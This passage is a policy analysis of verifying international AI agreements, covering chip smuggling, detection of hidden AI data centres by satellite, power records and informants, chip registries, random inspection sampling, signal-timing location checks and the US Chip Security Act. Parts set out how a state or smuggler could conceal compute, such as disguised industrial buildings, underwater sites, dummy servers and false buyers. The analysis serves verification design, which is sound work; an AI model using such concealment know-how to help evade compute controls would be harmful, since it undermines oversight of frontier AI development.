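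A frontier project also needs researchers with scarce skills. Colleagues may notice if several of these researchers disappear from public work, and anyone on the project could become an informant. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for this kind of agreement. Secret projects will be harder to detect this way if AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people will need to know about them.

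The supply of chips is probably the strongest constraint. Only a few companies make AI chips, and the same is true of mining machines, but AI chips also depend on fast memory from three manufacturers. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today, but a country outside the agreement could make AI chips openly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, though even 1% of Nvidia's output would be far more than one hidden cluster needs.

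### Why it can be easier

Miners stop when they lose money, so a government can drive them out by raising their costs. A state AI programme doesn't need to make a profit. It could afford grey-market prices and its electricity bills, and it would have no customers to advertise to.

An AI developer also has much less to hide. Iran's illegal miners were using at least 1,400 MW in 2025, by the lower official estimate. At about 1 kW per H100, that would power 140 clusters of 10,000 chips. A limit on dangerous AI training may fail if it misses even one cluster, while a mining ban can miss a tenth of the machines and still largely work.

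Timing helps the developer too. The illegal farm near Krasnoyarsk ran for about half a year before the utility found it. A miner caught at that point loses the machines and all future income. A developer with 10,000 H100s would have finished a 10^25 FLOP run in the first month and could already have copied the model elsewhere.

Specialised Bitcoin machines can only mine, so finding a hall full of them in China is strong evidence of an offence. But AI chips have many lawful uses, so an inspector who finds 10,000 of them still has to work out what they have been used for.

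For a private company or a criminal group, the need for linked chips, skilled staff and maintenance probably outweighs these advantages. A rich state can solve most of those problems with money and secrecy, but it can't overcome a shortage of chips as easily unless it makes its own.

### The cases nobody has found

The known evaders all got caught or attracted attention, but the most skilled evaders may have avoided both. Suppose there are 100 careless smugglers, of whom the authorities catch half, and 100 skilled ones, of whom they catch 5%. Investigators would know of 55 smugglers, 50 of them careless. The overall detection rate would be 27.5%, close to the 25% that Epoch AI assumes, but a skilled smuggler would have a 95% chance of escaping detection. Anyone who studied only the 55 known cases would greatly underestimate how competent smugglers are.

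Estimates of the total don't remove this bias. CNAS (2025) describes its figure for 2024 as "an extrapolation of known cases". Epoch AI uses a detection rate to adjust the number of cases, but this doesn't show how the undetected ones worked. Epoch AI also points out that grey-market sellers have to let customers find them, so journalists can find them too, whereas a company that smuggles chips for its own use doesn't have to be visible to customers. All the diversion cases Epoch AI knows of went through middlemen, which may be because most smuggling does or because middlemen are easier to catch.

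Measurements that don't depend on catching anyone, such as the gap in the Malaysian trade data and the fall in Kuwait's electricity load, are a useful check on the extent of evasion. Bitcoin's total hash rate is a better one, but AI training leaves no comparable public record. Even for Bitcoin, foreign proxies made the data by country unreliable.

Known cases can also overstate evasion, because some suspicions may be wrong. The US cited only a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion when it blacklisted Megaspeed, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The company accounts for about 40% of the compute in Epoch AI's list of known cases. If the census found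 every chip and outside inspectors confirmed it, the simple version of Epoch AI's diversion estimate would fall from about 610,000 H100-equivalents to about 435,000.

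## Finding undeclared AI data centres

Even 435,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled compute would be enough for more than 40 clusters of 10,000 chips. If someone assembled one in secret, an authority would have to find the building.

Koopmanschap and Barten give the most explicit estimate of how large a hidden site could be. They think an authority could find most undisguised sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that detection gets much harder below that size. If owners disguise their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. This is worrying because 10,000 H100s is about the smallest cluster on which anyone would attempt a 10^26 FLOP training run.

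### How the signs fade with size

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat usually sits outside the building or on its roof.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and typically needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the building might cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building would be unusual.

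Air-cooled chillers are enough to cool a data centre of 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 MW. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also use these long, box-shaped units. A data centre of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43% of US commercial buildings have.

This is roughly how Koopmanschap and Barten rate the chance of detecting an undisguised site:

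| Method | Needed from the host state | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Aerial photographs | Access to its airspace | Good | Good | Uncertain | Poor |
| Power records | Cooperation from utilities | Good | Uncertain | Uncertain | Poor |

With active concealment, all three methods become uncertain at 100,000 and poor at every smaller size.

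The second column, which shows how much access each method requires from the suspected country, matters as much as the others. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) also sorts detection methods by access. Against a state that is cheating, an authority can count only on satellites, foreign suppliers' records and spies.

### How good is the satellite evidence?

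The 10 MW figure rests on one small study. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range.

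A perfect score above 10 MW also doesn't prove much if the sample is small. A classifier that finds 20 out of 20 sites could still miss up to 14% of similar sites, at the usual 95% confidence level. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

A newer test, *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), gave less encouraging results. It measured how well general-purpose satellite-image models recognise different kinds of infrastructure. Its F1 score combines the share of real sites that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. On data centres, the models scored between 0.33 and 0.51, while a baseline that used random features scored 0.29. If the two shares are equal, the best model found about half of the data centres, and about half of its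 alarms were wrong. A purpose-built system should do better, since these were general models with only a simple classifier on top.

False alarms are a serious problem when a search covers a whole country. Suppose there are 100,000 buildings worth checking, five of which are hidden AI sites. A classifier that finds 90% of the real sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would produce four or five correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

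People who use satellite images to study data centres usually have some idea of where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that the images are good for following construction but "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". The study deals mainly with sites of at least 50–100 MW.

Epoch AI's researchers learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from a newspaper article. According to Epoch AI's methodology, they then searched images of the right county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. A secret project would have no newspaper article pointing to it, and its buildings probably wouldn't resemble those at a known site.

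Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. But Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, even though one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Amazon isn't trying to hide these buildings, yet they lack the main visible sign, so the claim that data centres are "mostly detectable" at 10 MW looks somewhat optimistic. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

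Satellites are more useful while a site is under construction. In April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but satellite images from that month showed that much of the foundation was missing. Free images with a resolution of ten metres show land clearing and new buildings. Sharper commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to FAS. Photographing all of China once would therefore cost at least $144 million, which a government could afford but would not want to pay every month. It would be cheaper to look for construction in the free images and buy sharper ones only of suspicious places.

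Heat sensors may help tell a working data centre from a warehouse. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images, released a 3.5-metre-resolution image that showed cooling systems and substations operating at a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. This was the vendor's own demonstration on one of the largest data centres in the United States, so it is weak evidence that heat sensors could find an unknown 10 MW site.

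### Power records and the lessons from mining

A utility can easily see a 10 MW load that hardly changes between day and night, but other customers have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Pilz and Heim's estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide in 2023, which is probably an undercount. Paper mills, chemical plants and smelters also run day and night, as do Bitcoin mines, which average 75 MW each in the US government's count.

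If utilities cooperate, the list of customers above 10 MW is short enough for an authority to ask each one what the power is for and visit those with poor answers. This would be impractical at 100 kW, because a hidden site would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

Power records exposed miners who stole electricity or filled ordinary homes with machines. An AI company that pays for an industrial connection would leave neither clue. The utility would record its load accurately but might never ask what the power was for.

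China's experience is more worrying, because mining there resumed at nearly 2 GW and some power stations profited from it. A state-backed AI project could hide more easily than those miners, since it could instruct the utility to keep quiet. Power records are useful for finding such a project only if foreign inspectors can read the meters themselves.

An operator can also avoid the grid by generating its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fairly easy at any size, and less suspicious now that ordinary data centres are doing it too. But the generators can themselves reveal a data centre, at least a large one above ground. In April 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's data centre in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although the company's permits covered only 15.

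### An untraced chip is not a hidden chip

Another approach is to count the world's AI chips and see how many are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the facilities that held 15% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. Epoch AI has since found many more sites, and by 3 December 2026 it estimated that its map covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The 15% and 46% figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a share of chips and the second is a share of computing power.

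Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million chips to buyers in China, which it treats as a single group. The remaining 3.36 million belong to "other" owners. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, these are mostly smaller cloud companies, along with government-backed projects, businesses that run their own models and national laboratories. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, openly operates 850 MW of active data centres, enough for several hundred thousand chips. The 4.5 million figure is therefore not evidence of a secret stockpile.

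Some chips are also in transit. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, so months may pass before the chips are running anywhere.

The totals are also estimates. An error of 5% in the world total would equal the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents for Google's own TPU chips alone. A cluster of 10,000 chips is 0.05% of the world total, which is too small for any estimate built from sales reports to detect.

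A chip can have a known owner and still be in an unknown location. Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, not where they are. Customs records listed Megaspeed's purchases under its own name, but investigators still could not say where all the hardware had gone. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but this holds only if no known owner is hiding any. If a government were cheating, chips that a domestic company had bought openly would be an obvious source for a hidden cluster.

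The search is easier because five US companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and the US government can question all of them. China is harder to survey. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by an intelligence company and a think tank, counts more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. It identifies more than 750 exaFLOPS of planned capacity, seven times the official goal for 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals the capacity of about 750,000 H100s, or 3,000 per site. The two counts may not cover the same sites, but they suggest that many of China's openly announced AI data centres draw only about 3 MW. Analysts might not recognise sites this small in satellite images, and an inspector who found one would still have to work out whether anyone had declared it.

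### Suppliers and informants

A large AI site needs electrical transformers, chillers and network switches as well as chips, so the companies that sell this equipment may know about the site. Foreign suppliers can share their records without the host country's permission, but domestic suppliers generally can't. A country that makes its own equipment may leave few records abroad.

The site also needs staff to maintain the hardware. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would have about five a day. Software can handle some of these, but others require a technician to replace a part or clean a cable.

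Developers credited 287 people on GPT-4, 529 on Llama 3 and 1,254 on Gemini, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025). These credits probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

Suppose each person on a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is then:

| People who know | Each has a 1% chance of reporting | Each has a 0.1% chance of reporting |
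|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 287 | 94% | 25% |

The difference between the columns is why careful vetting and fear of punishment matter so much. Employees' decisions aren't really independent either, because a government that frightens one into silence will probably frighten the others. But Baker and colleagues point out that even if AI takes over much of the research, someone will probably still have to build and repair the data centre.

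An authority can try to raise those percentages. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also proposes asylum for informants and their families, which would probably matter more than money to someone in a police state. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that an employer could not tell who had asked for a meeting. The host has to agree to such meetings, but national intelligence agencies can gather information without its agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from these agencies.

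None of these methods will find very small research clusters. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Searching for data centres can therefore limit large training runs, but research that makes smaller runs more effective could continue.

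### Underwater, underground or in an ordinary building

The most detailed recent work on covert sites is a September 2026 study of underwater data centres. It considers a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 150–200 MW, and concludes that such a site could be almost impossible to see once it is running. In most coastal waters, currents would spread the heat until the change in surface temperature was smaller than natural variation. Hydrophones might pick up the hum of the site's transformers from 5 to 20 km away, but wind farms and ships make similar sounds, and the hydrophones would usually have to be inside the host country's territorial waters.

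Building the site would be much more conspicuous. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the heavy power cable it needs, and outsiders can track them using satellite radar and the signals that commercial ships broadcast. Ships would also have to return repeatedly for repairs. However, a cable laid before an agreement began, or during other commercial work, might attract no attention. Governments that expect to sign an agreement should therefore start collecting images and shipping records well in advance.

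According to the study, an ordinary-looking industrial building is the easiest place to hide a large cluster, because deliveries and staff would seem normal. Underground sites are the next easiest. Both may be easier to detect after construction than an underwater site, but an authority would have to notice them among thousands of legitimate buildings. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from underground machinery only from nearby, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

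### Inspecting suspected sites

Baker and colleagues treat inspections for undeclared clusters as a supplementary measure. They point out that someone first has to identify a suspicious site, usually from satellite images or public information, which are unlikely to reveal a well-hidden one. Spreading training over many small sites makes detection even harder. Baker and colleagues put more trust in informants and in checking random samples of chips from the factory onwards.

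Inspections are a poor way to search for undeclared data centres, but they are how an authority settles a suspicion. The Megaspeed case has dragged on for two years partly because nobody has had the right to enter every building that might hold the company's chips.

Combining signals would keep the number of inspections manageable. In the earlier example, images alone wrongly flagged 1,000 buildings out of 100,000. If power records wrongly flag 2% of buildings and the errors are independent, only about 20 buildings would be wrongly flagged by both. The real number would be higher, because some buildings, such as cold-storage warehouses, have both large cooling equipment and a steady power load. Requiring both signals would also miss more real sites. If images catch 90% of them and power records catch 80%, both would catch only 72%, again assuming independent errors. Inspectors could start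 with the buildings flagged by both, then work through the others as time allows.

The best-known precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state. The inspected state has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this power. It may have deterred violations, but it seems at least as likely that governments avoid making accusations that might prove wrong. If so, an AI agreement would do better to make such inspections routine. Scher suggests international search warrants approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted, which would make the decision less political.

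Giving little notice of an inspection matters less at a large site than at a small one. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fills about 1,250 eight-chip servers and has a 10 MW cooling plant, which is too much to remove overnight. A cluster of 100 fits in 13 servers, which could be trucked away before inspectors got in. If the host refuses entry, Baker and colleagues suggest that the authority could presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

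Inspectors should also check declared data centres, because an undeclared cluster could be hidden inside one. Satellite images wouldn't reveal it, since a declared data centre is expected to have large fans and a substation. The IAEA deals with the equivalent problem at nuclear plants by comparing them with their plans, including during construction, to make sure there are no hidden rooms or pipes. At a data centre, inspectors could also compare the power entering the building with what the declared chips should use. An extra 10 MW would be obvious at a 20 MW site, but at a 1 GW site it would be a difference of 1%, which hot weather could easily explain.

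## Registries, chip tracking and location checks

Comparing a data centre's power use with its declared chips works only with a reliable list of the chips, which no one has today. Seven of the eight proposed AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations, but only three include inspections of the factories that make the chips. Omitting these inspections may be a mistake, because one of the largest known leaks of AI hardware began with an order at a factory.

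### From wafer to scrap

An AI chip starts as a die, a small rectangle of silicon cut from a wafer that holds dozens of them. Another plant then packages the die, which means mounting it together with fast memory to make a working chip. A registry would follow the hardware roughly like this:

1. The foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) reports how many wafers it processed for each customer and how many working dies they yielded.
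2. The packaging plant reports how many dies arrived and which finished chips they went into. Each chip gets a permanent identity, ideally a secret key inside the silicon rather than a number on a sticker.
3. Whenever a chip changes hands or moves to another site, the sender and the recipient both report it. The transfer stays open in the registry until the two reports match.
4. Inspectors pick chips from the registry at random and ask to see them.
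5. At regular intervals, the authority checks whether each holder's figures add up.
6. When a chip breaks, its owner hands it in or destroys it in front of a witness, and the authority closes the entry.

Suppose an operator starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 6,000, sends 1,500 to another company and scraps 300. It should now have 24,200. If inspectors can find only 23,700, the operator has to explain what happened to 500 chips.

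Asking both the sender and the recipient for a report makes it harder to invent a destination. ALX Solutions' export papers named freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Under this system, each of those companies would have had to confirm that it held the chips and later say where it sent them. A smuggler could still recruit a recipient willing to lie, but that recipient would then have to account for the chips for years.

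Scrapping is easy to neglect. If an owner of 100,000 chips reports that 5% failed in a year when only 2% did, it has 3,000 working chips that the registry no longer lists. Owners should therefore have to present each chip they report as failed.

Koopmanschap and Barten think this kind of tracking is technically sufficient for new chips if governments also refuse transfers out of the system by default. They add that theft in transit would matter more if dangerous training eventually required fewer chips.

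### Choosing which chips to check

If 5% of a declared stock of chips is missing, a chip that an inspector picks at random has a 95% chance of being there. The chance that 60 such chips are all there is 0.95^60, or 4.6%. So 60 checks will find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time, and that figure is nearly the same for a stock of 5,000 chips as for one of 5 million.

The inspector has to pick chips from the registry and then ask to see them, because a sample picked from the machines in the hall can't reveal that any chips are missing. The inspector also has to read each chip's electronic identity before anyone can bring a substitute from another building.

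Spreading checks across servers also matters, because chips usually go missing a whole server at a time. A server usually holds eight chips, so an inspector who checks every chip in eight servers has looked at 64 chips but made only eight independent checks. If 5% of the servers are missing, the inspector has a 34% chance of finding a gap. Checking one chip in each of 60 servers would be much more likely to find one.

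The number of checks rises quickly when the missing share is small. This table shows how many an authority would need to have a 95% chance of noticing that 10,000 chips were missing, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run:

| Declared stock | Share missing | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 200,000 | 5% | 59 |
| 1 million | 1% | 299 |
| 20 million (about the world total) | 0.05% | 5,990 |

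Random checks can therefore test a single large operator with little effort, but they are a slow way to find one missing cluster somewhere in the world, since 5,990 chips could be at thousands of different sites.

A single missing chip also doesn't prove much, because records contain mistakes. If clerks have entered 0.5% of a stock wrongly, 299 checks will turn up one or two innocent gaps on average. The authority would have to decide in advance how many gaps justify a full count.

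### Two million dies for the wrong customer

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI processor sold by the Chinese company Huawei, and found a die made by TSMC. US rules had effectively barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC alerted the US government. It also found that the die matched one it had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the mining-machine maker Bitmain, and it stopped supplying Sophgo.

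All three companies denied wrongdoing. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, and Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the rules changed. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and had sent TSMC a report to prove it. Sophgo's denial doesn't explain how a die matching its order got into a Huawei processor.

The think tank CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies. Policy analyst Lennart Heim put the number at almost 3 million.

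Huawei's later processor, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies and is about 80% as fast as an H100. CSIS reported that about a quarter of these processors failed during packaging. At that rate, 2 million dies would make 750,000 working processors, or 600,000 H100-equivalents, and 3 million would make 900,000. Huawei also needed fast memory for every processor, so the real figure may be lower. Even so, a single false customer at a foundry may have supplied about as much computing power as all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 660,000 H100-equivalents.

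A registry that began with finished Nvidia chips, or with exports from the United States, would have contained none of this. Starting at the foundry would have helped, but not immediately, because the first entry would have listed Sophgo, which was apparently the wrong name. The next entries would have been much harder to fake, because Sophgo would have had to report which plant packaged the 2 million dies and where the finished chips were. If 60 to 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer, the order took at least 25,000 wafers. Sophgo was a small company with no large data centres or famous customers, and it would have struggled to explain what they were for.

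In January 2025, BIS responded by blacklisting Sophgo and issuing a due-diligence rule for foundries. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process (16/14 nanometres or finer) is a restricted AI chip. There are two main ways to overcome this presumption. One is for the chip's designer to be approved by BIS or meet its conditions for authorisation. The other is for the foundry, or a packaging company on BIS's approved list, to package the chip outside China and Macau and confirm that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, which is too few for a leading AI chip.

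This is a sensible design, because the transistor count comes from a company that physically has the chip rather than from the customer's paperwork. Foundries must also send BIS reports about customers that the agency has not fully vetted. But the rule applies at the point of sale and doesn't track a chip after an approved designer takes delivery, so it provides only the first entry in a registry.

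Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more, since the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. In March 2026, 17 months after the discovery, TSMC was still under investigation, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants compulsory chip tracking.

### Timing a chip's reply

A registry records where a chip is supposed to be. Location verification tests whether the chip could be there, using the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

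A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. The signature shows which chip answered. The random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance. If the round trip took a time *t* and light travels at speed *c*, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2.

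Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent is at most 1,500 km away. In optical fibre, light travels at about two thirds of that speed, which would lower the limit to 1,000 km. Cables also bend, and network equipment and signing the reply add time, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit.

Each millisecond of response time adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server, so the method can often identify a country or region but never a building. Its usefulness depends on the server's location. The Chinese mainland and Hainan island are both more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds is not in either. Bangkok is only about 830 km from the southern tip of Yunnan province, so an answer to a Bangkok server rules out China only if it arrives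 within 5.5 milliseconds.

Delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show that anything is wrong. If a congested connection means a chip in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, takes 30 milliseconds to answer, the test can only place it within 4,500 km, an area that includes much of China. The server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, which removes most of the false alarms caused by busy networks.

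The method works only if the key stays secret, because anyone with a copy could answer from a computer near the server while the chip was somewhere else. Each chip therefore needs its own key, so that a compromised key affects only that chip, and the manufacturer also has to protect its own systems.

Baker and colleagues think security features inside chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any verification method, but that they still have severe security weaknesses and unsolved technical problems, including that a country may not trust chips made by its rival. They expect that determined states will probably be able to get around such features until researchers make substantial progress. This is a serious limit for a treaty between great powers, but it matters less for stopping a trader who wants to resell 500 chips quickly, because even a moderately difficult attack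 on every chip would reduce his profit.

A location check also does not identify who is using the chip. The result for a chip in Malaysia is the same whether a local bank uses it or a laboratory in Shanghai rents it over a network.

### What Nvidia's software covers

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that the service had become generally available for free. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU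 Locations* explains that the software estimates location from communication delays and data that the servers report about themselves.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software was voluntary until 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang faced House investigators. Nvidia then announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the software, so that they can prove the identity and location of their hardware when BIS audits them. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia is also hiring a chief compliance officer who will report to the board as well as to Huang, which seems useful given the conflicting accounts of who knew what about Megaspeed.

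So far the software covers a little over 100,000 chips, which is about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips and fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported.

The new requirement targets the right kind of company. If it had existed in 2024, Megaspeed would have had to run the software or refuse, and a refusal would have been a warning sign a year before Nvidia stopped selling to it. But the requirement doesn't cover front companies inside the United States, such as the Florida realty firm in the Janford case, or foreign buyers who say the chips are for their own use. It also has to apply to Nvidia's distributors, because Megaspeed apparently kept buying through an intermediary after Nvidia's ban, and a cloud company that switches the software off could try the same.

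Older chips are another gap. Nvidia told Reuters in December 2025 that the location feature would come first to its Blackwell chips, which have better security features for this purpose than the H100 and A100. Many of the chips in the smuggling cases were H100s and A100s.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make such checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which members introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July it was one of three chip bills due to join the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks' office.

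Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott's approval on 3 December removed the last obstacle among congressional leaders. Faisal expected the text within days. The Act had not become law as of 5 December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The Act would not necessarily require location checks. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several mechanisms that would satisfy it:

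- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic certificates from a US-headquartered company that its chips are all accounted for
- timed replies to a trusted server
- other methods that the Commerce Secretary chooses.

The draft accepts a certificate only if the US company keeps continuous, secure control of the chips. This would suit an American cloud provider with a data centre in Johor, but a company that sells servers and ships them away could not use it. That exclusion matters because insiders at American sellers allegedly took part in some of the smuggling.

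The committee's March 2026 text still describes the audits as "periodic". Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. She is right, because the alleged smugglers in the Super Micro case had time to set out dummy servers before the inspectors came, and a timetable would give every holder the same chance. The word "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, so the Commerce Department could still require them when it writes the regulations.

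Rehman also points out that the bill's deadlines have become longer. The 2025 version would have required exported chips to have a security mechanism within 180 days, while the committee's version allows a year. The Commerce Department would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. If the bill became law this month, basic checks might not be compulsory until December 2027, or stronger ones until December 2030, though the department could act sooner.

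Two other provisions of the Act matter for a future registry. Exporters would have to tell BIS if a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be or if there were signs of tampering. These reports would give BIS a steady supply of leads that it now has to find for itself. The Act would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. The record would also cost little compared with the checks, and one begun in 2030 would not cover the millions of chips sold before then.

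The duty applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it to or within a foreign country. It therefore seems not to cover sales between American companies, or chips already installed abroad until their next transfer.

A proposal to reward informants has made less progress. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give people who report export violations 10–30% of the resulting fines, or at least $100 million from a $1 billion fine. It is not among the three bills that Senator Banks's office listed.

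### Feasibility, privacy and sales

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own staff disagreed, and that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the outlet's questions, so this is only Foster's account. It is more believable because Nvidia has made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers. It is fair to call tracking untested if that means no one has tried to defeat it at scale.

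The privacy objection is that customers would have to let a US company or agency watch their equipment. A timed reply needs to reveal only the chip's identity and a rough maximum distance, not what the chip is computing. Fleet Intelligence collects more because it is also a maintenance tool. A law that required only the timed reply, and let customers decide whether to share anything else, would be easier to defend.

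Security is a harder problem, because any feature that answers outside messages could have flaws that attackers can use. Foreign buyers may also suspect that a chip that can report its location can be switched off remotely. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, and cited American proposals for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of a verification tool to enforce rules. It would be simpler to build the system without any way to switch chips off. Foreign customers would have less to fear, and inspectors could still use the location data.

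Some industry groups also worry that tracking would reduce American companies' sales abroad. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter from companies that reject this argument. Supporters of the bill say that location checks would let exporters sell to countries like Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that the chips would move on to China. Firms that sell location checks would profit from a mandate, but the supporters' argument has become stronger since November, when BIS began to require licences for chips going to both countries. A buyer who accepts location checks could reasonably expect a faster licence. Sales to buyers who would refuse any check might well fall, but the checks are partly meant to prevent such sales.

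### Which tool would have caught what

Setting the tools against the tricks in the smuggling cases shows that no single tool deals with all of them:

| Problem | Registry from the factory | Random inspection | Location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | Helps if the identity is inside the chip | Works if the inspector reads the chip electronically | Works, since labels play no part |
| Dummy servers | Doesn't detect them | Works if the inspector switches machines on | Works, since dummies can't reply |
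| False buyer | Helps, since the buyer must keep accounting for the chips | Helps once the chips have moved | Works only if the chips leave the permitted area |
| Older chips without the feature | Works with serial numbers, less securely | Works | Fails unless an update can add the feature |
| Chips in storage | Works | Works with a power supply | Fails, since the chips are switched off |

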